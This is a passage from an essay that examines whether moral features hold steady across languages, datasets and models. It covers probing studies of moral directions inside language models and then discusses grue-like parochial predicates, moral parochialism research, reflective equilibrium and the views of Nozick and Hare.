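Farid and colleagues' results suggest that the distinction matters in practice. In 264,897 decisions on translated dilemmas, the presence of words associated with care predicted that a model would call an act permissible in four of the six languages. On UniMoral, the importance that people in each language gave to care didn't significantly predict the models' choices in any language. These results are hard to compare because the two analyses measured care differently, and UniMoral had only 194 dilemmas per language, so its analysis could have missed a modest effect. The same program also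 translated both the dilemmas and the list of care words, so a mistake it made in both would make the feature look more stable than it was.

### Moral directions inside a model

Researchers can also look for moral features inside a model. Each stage of the model's processing, or *layer*, represents a text as a long list of numbers. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "acceptable", from those numbers. The weights it learns define a *direction*, and researchers can check whether the same direction predicts the label on other texts.

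Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on each of the five parts of ETHICS and tested each on the other four. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on deontology was right 67% of the time on virtue, but one trained on commonsense morality was right only 51% of the time on justice. Paraphrasing the scenarios also changed many of the probes' predictions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the probes rely partly on the wording of each part's templates.

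A direction can work across datasets and still depend on wording. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes questions about moral rules from questions about consequences. The researchers trained it on three sources at a time and tested it on the fourth, and it was right at least 90% of the time on three of the four. But on questions rewritten to remove the original templates, it scored only 0.594, while a simple keyword search scored 0.750. The sources may have been different environments for many purposes, but most of them contained the same telltale words.

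A more demanding test uses texts that other people collected for another purpose. Yu, Yi and colleagues derived directions for the five moral foundations from short stories about moral violations, then tested them on Reddit posts labelled by human annotators (*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, 2026). The directions carried over to the posts in all 35 combinations of foundation and base model (a model not yet trained to follow instructions). Because the posts had different writers, annotators and style, the habits of the story writers are unlikely to explain the result.

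The effect could be small, however, since the authors report only that every AUROC was above 0.55. They also took each result from the layer where the direction worked best. In one base model the direction pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers, so the choice of layer mattered a lot.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared directions from short moral sentences with directions from dilemmas in which two moral foundations conflict. A dilemma's direction overlapped 2.7 times as much with the directions for its own two foundations as with those for a mismatched pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both sets of texts from handwritten examples, so similar phrasing could account for some of the overlap.

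A feature that holds across independent datasets may still not be a moral feature. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found ten components in each of 14 models that strongly affected the model's answers to moral questions. On scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset the researchers hadn't written, removing these components eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random components.

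But Liga and colleagues also tested 227 pairs of phrases that differed in morality, in some other standard such as manners or prudence, or only in ways that didn't reflect on anyone's conduct. The components accounted for as much of the effect for questions about whether something was rude or unwise as for questions about whether it was immoral. Another set of internal features, which had seemed to detect moral content, responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt. Adding more moral datasets would not have revealed either fact, because they all consist of moral questions, often in the same words.

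Directions found in one model work poorly in another. According to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), probes lost between 32.5% and 47.6% of their performance when moved between a Llama and a Qwen model, and did no better than a guess from overall frequencies. The two models could still store the same information along different directions, just as C and D contained the same information as the positions of two particles.

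The same question arises across languages within one model. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) calls it an open question whether a moral direction extracted from English text can change a model's answers in another language.

### What the environments share

The table lists what each design holds constant and which explanation it can rule out if a feature is stable. In every row except the last, each comparison is within one model at a time, so the model and its training are also constant.

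| Study | What changes | What else stays the same | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues, translated sets | Language | Dilemmas, human labels, translator, question format | The model reacts to the words of one language |
| Farid and colleagues, UniMoral | Language, dilemmas, annotators | Question format | One set of dilemmas or annotators is unusual |
| Li and colleagues | Language of story and of reasoning, separately | Dilemmas, the models that rated them, question format | The feature works only in one story language or one reasoning language |
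| Skórski | Language | Posts, labels, translator, hashtags | The label is detectable only in English wording |
| Xu and colleagues | Part of ETHICS | Benchmark, two-choice format | One part's templates explain the result |
| *Rule vs. Consequence* | Source of the questions | The contrast between rules and consequences, many keywords | One source's style explains the result |
| Yu and colleagues | Writers, annotators, style of text | English, the five foundations | The original writers' habits explain the result |
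| Reblitz-Richardson | Sentences or dilemmas | The model that wrote the texts | The feature occurs only in one kind of text |
| Liga and colleagues | Kind of standard, presence of "morally" | English, sentence templates, annotators | The feature responds only to the word "morally" |
| *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* | Model | Method of probing | One model's peculiarities explain the result |

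The training text may differ between languages. Farid and colleagues searched the training data of one model, OLMo-2, for passages that matched its answers. Among the matching web pages whose language they could identify, about 97% of those for English answers were in English, and 89% of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese. A match doesn't show that a page influenced an answer, and all of these pages helped train the same model.

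The studies also share material. Four of them use ETHICS, two use CMoralEval, and Yu and colleagues used Reddit posts from a collection that Skórski translated. Galton's problem therefore applies to benchmarks as well as to cultures, and several studies that agree may amount to fewer independent tests than they seem to.

### Six translations and six benchmarks

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 stories, half of which have a victim. Annotators judged the act described to be wrong in 80% of the stories with a victim and 20% of the others. Half the stories are long, and annotators judged the act wrong in 60% of the long stories and 40% of the short ones. Long and short stories differ only because the writers happened to describe wrong acts in more detail.

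One researcher has versions of the benchmark in six languages, all with the same labels. Another collects five more benchmarks of the same size and make-up, each with its own writers and annotators. We count a translated story as long if the original was long.

| Share judged wrong | Stories with a victim | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| Six translations | 80% in all six | 60% in all six |
| Six separate benchmarks | 80%, 79%, 81%, 78%, 82%, 80% | 60%, 48%, 55%, 41%, 52%, 44% |

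Both features pass perfectly across the translations. Across the separate benchmarks, the figures for stories with a victim vary no more than we would expect by chance, since a share based on 500 stories is typically off by about 1.8 percentage points. The figures for long stories vary far more, so length fails. Only the second researcher's results, though messier, give us a reason to trust one feature over the other.

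The translations can also make a result look more certain than it is. They supply 3,000 entries with a victim, but the six versions of a story always have the same label. By the formula for related societies in the previous section, with a correlation of 1, the 3,000 entries give only as much information as 500 independent ones. Someone who treated all 3,000 as independent would put the typical error at 0.7 points, which is too low.

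The same test can use a model's own verdicts instead of the annotators' labels. If the model condemns 80% of the stories with a victim in all six languages, we can rule out that it is reacting to particular English words. The writers' habits could still explain the verdicts, because every translation preserves them. Six separate English benchmarks would have the opposite strengths, since they vary the writers but not the language.

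Six separate benchmarks in six languages would test both explanations at once, and passing would be the strongest evidence. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the language, stories and annotators would all have changed. After a failure across translations, we at least know to look at the language or the translator.

None of these designs rules out that a feature is invariant because of the model itself. If a company trained its model to condemn any act with a victim, the model would probably do so in every language and on every benchmark. Testing models from other companies would help, but each would add less evidence than an independent model, because they probably share much of their training text. A feature that passed the tests in every model might still reflect only what people who write online tend to condemn.

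## Whether the choice already requires moral judgement

People who write online may condemn too little, and so may people everywhere. Comparing societies won't reveal a blind spot that they all have. A shared blind spot is a real possibility, since *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* describes group loyalty and its biases as present in all human societies.

### A moral predicate like grue

Call an act wrong* if it harms a member of the agent's own society. Harming an outsider is never wrong*.

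If an archive describes only disputes between neighbours, every harmful act in it is wrong*, just as every green stone examined before t is grue. Harm and wrong* differ only over outsiders, where they imply opposite conclusions about what to do. The 60-society study's definition of respect for property allowed something similar.

Now suppose the data do include outsiders, and that people everywhere condemn most harm to insiders and excuse most harm to outsiders. A researcher collects 400 acts by members of society A and 400 by members of society B. In each set, half of the acts affect an insider and half affect an outsider, and half of each kind harm the person affected. People in both societies condemn 90% of the acts that harm an insider and 10% of the rest.

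| Share that people judge wrong | Society A | Society B | Insider affected | Outsider affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts | 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Harmless acts | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong* acts | 90% | 90% | 90% | No such acts |
| Acts that aren't wrong* | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Wrong* passes whether we divide the acts by society or by victim. Harm fails when we divide by victim, and it passes when we divide by society only because both societies deal with outsiders equally often. If three-quarters of the harmful acts in B had outsiders as victims, people there would condemn only 30% of harmful acts, and harm would also fail when we divide by society.

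Wrong* passes because "own society" picks out different victims in each place. "Harms a member of A" would fail, because people condemn 90% of such acts in A and 10% in B. Wrong* is a little like grue, which picks out different colours at different times, but "one of our own" is a much more ordinary phrase than "grue".

### How far concern extends in practice

The example is exaggerated, but people's concern does have limits. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked 237 adults to rate seven harmful acts on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". The acts included stealing a stranger's money, beating one's wife without provocation and bribing a witness to lie. The participants came from five small-scale societies (in Bolivia, Ecuador, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia), a Ukrainian village and two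 urban areas of California. They then rated each act three more times, supposing in turn that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society.

The researchers expected natural selection to have given us weaker feelings about remote wrongs, because condemning people takes effort and makes enemies, while the benefits, such as a good reputation and protection from similar treatment, come mostly from those nearby. Among the acts that participants had first rated as bad, about 95% of the total, distance in time and distance in space each reduced condemnation in all seven societies, and an authority's approval reduced it in four.

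In *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, Piazza and Sousa (2016) drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. Depending on the society and the question, between 77% and 98% of responses still called the act bad, and between 56% and 83% didn't soften. The original team replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues, 2016), pointing out that the scale had only two grades of badness, so it could easily miss a change. Among people who did change their rating, those who condemned an act less when it happened far away outnumbered those who condemned it more by over 11 to 1.

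The two sides are mostly answering different questions. There is equally good evidence that distance softens condemnation and that most people still condemn. In a later study by Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, participants rated acts on a nine-point scale where 1 is extremely bad and 5 is neutral. Moving an act to a distant society raised its average rating from 1.98 to 2.23 in Los Angeles and from 2.01 to 2.61 in Seoul.

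These experiments changed where and when an act happened, so they changed the offender and the local rules as well as the victim. In *Does it matter who harmed whom?*, McKee, Kim and colleagues (2023) varied the victim directly. They asked 6,354 people in six countries to rate physical or emotional harm from 1 to 100, with insiders (such as relatives) or outsiders as offenders and victims. When an outsider caused physical harm, participants who felt equally close to both parties rated it about 6 points worse if the victim was an insider.

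McKee and colleagues conclude that people generally judge harm to insiders more harshly. But wrong* concerns what insiders do, and the pattern didn't hold when the offender was an insider. In those cases, the victim's group made no difference to ratings of physical harm, and participants rated emotional harm about 3 points worse if the victim was an outsider. Children don't always favour their own group either. *Group norms and moral development* describes a study in which children ignored group membership when judging physical aggression, particularly when it was intentional, but showed bias when judging other kinds.

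Partiality is clearer when people give things away. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden 2025) reports a survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. It defines universalism as the degree to which a person's altruism is invariant to the recipient's group, which is close to the invariance condition. Respondents divided an imaginary $1,000 between a member of one of their own groups and a stranger with the same standard of living. About 26% always divided it equally, and 17% gave the stranger at most a fifth. The average share for strangers ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia.

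So wrong* is an extreme version of a tendency many people have, and doesn't describe how they actually judge. A milder version, on which harming outsiders is wrong but less so, would raise the same problem.

### Dividing by victim

Someone who rejects wrong* will want to compare insiders with outsiders. But in the table this comparison counts against harm, because the outcome is what people say, and people excuse harm to outsiders.

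Suppose instead that we could record which acts are really wrong, and that these include all the harmful ones. Harm then passes the invariance test whether we divide acts by society or by victim. Among acts that aren't wrong*, a third are really wrong in each society, so wrong* also passes when we divide by society. But it fails when we divide by victim, because none of these acts are really wrong if they affect an insider and half are if they affect an outsider. Dividing by victim therefore exposes wrong*, but only to someone who already knows that harming outsiders is wrong.

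We can also justify dividing environments by victim without relying on any moral view. As with cultures, we can choose the environments to test a rival explanation, here that people condemn harm because doing so protects them and their allies. If that were right, people would condemn harm less when the victim is an outsider. A researcher who cared nothing for outsiders could make the comparison just to find out why people judge as they do.

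That researcher would have no grounds for rejecting wrong*, however. Even if self-protection explains why people excuse harm to outsiders, we can conclude that they are mistaken only if we add that a judge's own advantage doesn't affect whether an act is wrong. Most traditional Western moral theories would support this, since, as McKee and colleagues explain, they make wrongness depend on the kind of act and its consequences, not on who is involved. But this is a moral claim, and some ethicists make exceptions to it, for example for parents who favour their own children.

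So we can justify making the division without assuming that outsiders matter. But the result could equally be due to a fault in people's judgements or a fault in harm as a feature, and to justify choosing the first explanation we have to assume something very like the claim that outsiders matter.

### Whether the circle is vicious

One response is that the whole procedure is circular, so invariance provides no independent evidence about morality.

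For the choice between harm and wrong*, this seems right. Suppose a researcher is 60% confident that outsiders matter. If they do, wrong* will fail when we divide by victim. If they don't, the researcher has no reason to use real wrongness as an impartial judge would see it, and wrong* won't fail. The researcher knows all this before collecting any data, so running the test can't raise the 60%.

A test can depend on one moral assumption and still provide evidence about another. Suppose a researcher assumes that outsiders matter, and therefore studies only participants whose verdicts stay the same when the victim's group changes. The researcher then asks whether these participants respond to the harm an agent intended or to the harm that resulted, and whether the answer is the same in many societies. The assumption about outsiders doesn't settle either question in advance. People who share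 that assumption can therefore learn from the result, although the result won't persuade anyone who rejects the assumption.

### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Others accept that the reasoning is circular but deny that this is a problem. Goodman took this view of logic in the same book as the riddle. We justify a rule of inference by showing that it fits the inferences we accept, and we justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules we accept. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to change. Goodman thought that neither the rules nor the inferences need any further foundation.

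The political philosopher John Rawls applied this idea to ethics and called its result *reflective equilibrium*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method is now the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. It starts from *considered judgements*, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain or lose. We look for principles that fit and explain these judgements, and consider the arguments for and against each principle. Then we revise principles and judgements until they agree.

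A researcher could treat partitions in the same way. If wrong* passes the invariance test when acts are divided by society, but the researcher can't accept its implication that robbing foreigners is fine, that is a reason to distrust the partition. If a cherished rule about loyalty later fails when acts are divided by victim, and that partition has proved sensible elsewhere, the researcher has a reason to give up the rule.

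The requirement that judges have nothing to gain or lose already helps rule out wrong*. People who live off raids on their neighbours aren't well placed to judge them. But someone with no stake in a raid could still think that outsiders don't matter morally.

We also need to stop the researcher from assuming the conclusion at the start. The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed an independence constraint for this purpose, which requires the background theories that support a moral principle to rest, at least partly, on judgements other than the ones the principle was meant to fit. Daniels wanted to ensure that moral principles aren't just accidental generalizations, which was also Goodman's worry in his example of the third sons in a room.

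We could try to meet the constraint by starting from judgements about neighbours. We judge that it's bad to burn a neighbour's hand, and worse to burn it badly. A plausible explanation is that pain is bad because of how it feels. Pain feels the same to outsiders, so we should expect harming them to be wrong too. This conclusion doesn't rely on any judgement about outsiders. A defender of wrong* will answer that pain is bad because of how it feels to one of us. Every judgement about neighbours fits both explanations. The first is shorter and seems much more natural, but we have already seen that simplicity and naturalness settle little without other knowledge.

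The philosopher Richard Boyd would say that science is in no better position. Physicists who repeat an experiment control the temperature and ignore the day of the week because they rely on theories they already hold to judge which conditions matter. If those theories were badly wrong, the methods based on them would keep failing. The methods work, so the theories are probably at least roughly true. In *Realism, Approximate Truth, and Philosophical Method*, Boyd describes this as the characteristic argument for scientific realism, the view that successful science gives us knowledge of a world largely independent of our theories. He made a parallel case for ethics. If our moral beliefs are already roughly true, using them to choose our methods can lead to better beliefs, which can in turn lead to better methods.

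The comparison shows that depending on theory isn't a defect in itself. But the comparison helps ethics only if ethics has something like the success of physics, since that success was the reason to think physical theories were roughly true. If we start from bad beliefs, the same process of mutual improvement could take us further from the truth.

It could also lead different people to different conclusions. Suppose someone thinks that duties arise only between people who share a common life. This person accepts that we owe nothing to outsiders, finds it natural to divide acts by society, and finds that wrong* passes the invariance test. Someone else thinks that suffering matters wherever it occurs, divides acts by victim, and trusts harm as a moral feature. Each set of beliefs is coherent and includes a partition that supports the rest.

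Rawls allowed that there might be several equilibria, even for one person, and wrote that the method "does not presuppose the existence of objective moral truths". T. M. Scanlon, another defender, suggests finding where two people's views diverged and asking who made the better decision at that point. This can help if, for example, one of them began with the false belief that all foreigners are hostile. Where neither person made an identifiable mistake, Scanlon accepts that both views may be justified.

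That is a reasonable attitude to many moral disagreements, but it won't tell us which partition to use. Stich, in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, argues that reflective equilibrium can't solve the more general problem of choosing between different ways of thinking. In *Epistemic relativism*, Stich adds that accounts based on reflective equilibrium appear relativistic, since one system of reasoning may be best for one group and a quite different one for another. A habit of dividing cases by society or by victim is part of such a system.

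### Formal rules

A purely formal rule would avoid these problems, if we could find one that excludes wrong* without mentioning outsiders.

The philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral judgements are *universalizable*: if I call an act wrong, I have to say the same about every relevantly similar act, whoever is involved. This excludes "harms a member of A", because A is the name of a particular society. But it allows wrong*, because "Don't harm members of your own society" names no particular person or society and applies to everyone. Wrong* is also consistent with the supervenience of moral properties on non-moral ones, since being an outsider is a non-moral difference.

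We could say that the difference between insiders and outsiders isn't relevant, but then "relevantly similar" contains the moral view we hoped to do without. Hare's answer was to have people imagine themselves in the other person's position. A raider has to ask whether he would accept the raid if he were the outsider, and most raiders wouldn't want that. Hare came to think that, given the facts, this reasoning would lead us to give equal weight to everyone's preferences.

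A consistent raider could still reply, "I would hate being robbed and I'd fight back, but the robbers wouldn't be doing anything wrong." Soldiers sometimes think this way about enemy soldiers. If we insist that the raider's imagined dislike of being robbed counts against robbing others, we are counting outsiders' preferences.

Robert Nozick took a different route, in *Invariance and objectivity* (1998), and then in the book *Invariances* (2001). Nozick proposed that a fact is objective to the extent that it stays the same under all *admissible transformations*, which are roughly the permitted changes of viewpoint. The model is physics. Suppose a clock ticks twice, 10 seconds apart. To an observer who passes it at 60% of the speed of light, the ticks are 12.5 seconds apart in time, and they occur 7.5 light-seconds apart in space. The two observers disagree about both the time and the distance,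 but they agree about the quantity

(time)² − (distance)² = 10² − 0² = 12.5² − 7.5² = 100.

In Einstein's theory this quantity is invariant, but the time between the ticks changes with viewpoint. In the older physics of Galileo and Newton, the time between two events is the same from every viewpoint. What counts as objective therefore depends on which transformations we admit, much as what passes the invariance test depends on the partition. Physicists could use experiments to choose between the two theories because they predict different results for light and fast-moving particles, and the results favoured Einstein's.

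Nozick thought ethics had a similar structure, and pointed to the symmetry of the Golden Rule, which tells us to treat others as we would like them to treat us. To see what this would exclude, consider four changes to a story in which one person injures another:

- give the victim a different name;
- swap the offender and the victim;
- replace the victim with someone from another society;
- have the victim agree to the injury, as a boxer does.

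Of the three changes, only the third can turn an act that is wrong* into one that isn't. Swapping the two people's roles makes no difference, because they either share a society or don't, whichever of them strikes the other. If the Golden Rule requires only this symmetry, wrong* satisfies it.

Admitting every change we can think of won't give the result we want, because hardly anybody believes that wrongness should survive the fourth change. Consent often makes an injury acceptable. We therefore have to admit a change of society and exclude a change of consent. The obvious reason for doing so is that consent matters morally and membership of a society doesn't, and we can't establish that by experimenting with light.

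Nozick also appealed to the evolutionary function of ethics, which he took to be cooperation for mutual benefit. In his review *A Substitute for Knowing* (The Mises Review, 2001), David Gordon objects that a close-knit group able to prey on others would also have had an evolutionary advantage, so rules requiring aggression against strangers might also qualify as objective. Gordon allows that Nozick could say such rules don't generalize in the right way, but thinks this remains to be shown. The example of wrong* supports the objection, since a rule that merely permits such aggression does generalize. Gordon also has a separate reason for finding Nozick's construction unnecessary, since he believes we can simply see that some values are real.

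### A choice that expresses values

If neither adjustment nor formal rules can settle the choice of environments, perhaps there is no correct choice. *Anti-realists* about morality deny that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes. Many of them would say that a researcher who divides acts by victim is expressing concern for outsiders, that one who divides only by society is expressing different priorities, and that neither has discovered anything about wrongness.

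This helps explain how two people can agree about every injury and still disagree about wrong*, since they may care about different things. It also fits evidence about where such concern comes from. Cappelen and colleagues found that universalism is lower in countries with tight kinship networks and in those that historically relied on irrigation, which requires neighbours to work together closely. Within the same country, age groups that had lived longer under democracy were more universalist. So were migrants from more democratic countries, compared with other migrants living in the same place.

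But a belief can have social causes and still be true. Most people who accept Einstein's theory do so because they went to a certain kind of school. A realist can say that democracy makes people more universalist by giving them practice in seeing things from a stranger's point of view.

Research guided by values can still discover facts. Doctors study malaria because they care about people who have it, but what they learn about the parasite is true whether or not anyone cares. The anti-realist must also claim that, once we set our values aside, there is no fact for the invariance test to get right or wrong. The failure of the other answers makes this claim more plausible but doesn't establish it, because there might be a fact that we have no good way of discovering.

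Anti-realism also changes what the test is for. If the choice of partition expresses an outlook, we can still use the test to check whether our judgements are consistent with what we care about, but not whether we care about the right things.

### What could show that a choice was wrong

Someone who predicts that all emeralds are grue will eventually be proved wrong. The first emerald dug up after t will be green, and even a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" will see that it is bleen. We can therefore discover by observation that we chose a bad predicate, but only after the prediction fails.

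A person who accepts wrong* might watch a raid on a foreign village and see the injuries they expected. If their own people feel no guilt, the observer expected that too. Nothing in the scene contradicts the claim that the raid isn't wrong, so it is hard to say what would count as losing the bet.

One of several suggestions from moral naturalists is to appeal to explanatory success. The injustice of slavery seems to help explain why enslaved people revolted and why movements to abolish it grew. If wrongness explains such events and wrong* doesn't, we have a reason to prefer wrongness to wrong*, and this reason doesn't depend on our already caring about the victims. Its explanatory role would also be a reason to think wrongness is a natural property in the sense required by the theory of reference magnets.

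But a defender of wrong* can accept the history. People who suffer often fight back when they see a chance, and we can say so without mentioning injustice. The naturalist may answer that facts like these make up injustice, which is a higher-level cause like temperature. Even then, this evidence is available only when the victims are strong enough to cause trouble. If we relied on revolts to show that slavery was wrong, we would have less evidence against the most complete forms of oppression, which leave people unable to revolt.

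A related suggestion is that bad moral choices make societies unstable. Peter Railton argued in the 1980s that social arrangements which ignore a group's interests tend to produce discontent, which creates pressure for change. This gives observation a role, since anyone can check how long an arrangement lasts. But slavery lasted for thousands of years. A society that is kind to insiders and ruthless to everyone else may be very stable, particularly if a common enemy holds it together. We could count the unrest its raids cause abroad, but a defender of wrong* will ask why that unrest should matter.

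Boyd's proposal identifies goodness with a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. Researchers can learn a lot about whether an arrangement meets people's needs. But because the proposal refers to the needs of all humans, it includes outsiders from the start. Someone could define goodness* by the needs of insiders alone and study it just as carefully.

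A more modest test is to correct false factual beliefs behind people's judgements and see whether their verdicts change. Some people, for example, excuse harm to outsiders because they believe that outsiders feel less pain or are all dangerous. This test assumes only that a judgement deserves less trust if it rests on a falsehood, which a defender of wrong* should accept as readily as anyone else. If support for wrong* disappeared wherever people learned the facts, that would count against it, much as a green emerald counts against grue.

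We can't assume that better-informed people everywhere would agree about whom to count. Cappelen and colleagues found that in Western Europe, the United States and Australia, well-educated city dwellers were more universalist than other people, as we would expect if knowledge widened people's concern. In the rest of the world, they were significantly less universalist than other people. This evidence is indirect, because education is only a rough guide to what people know about outsiders, and the study looked at how people divide money, which isn't the same as judging harm.
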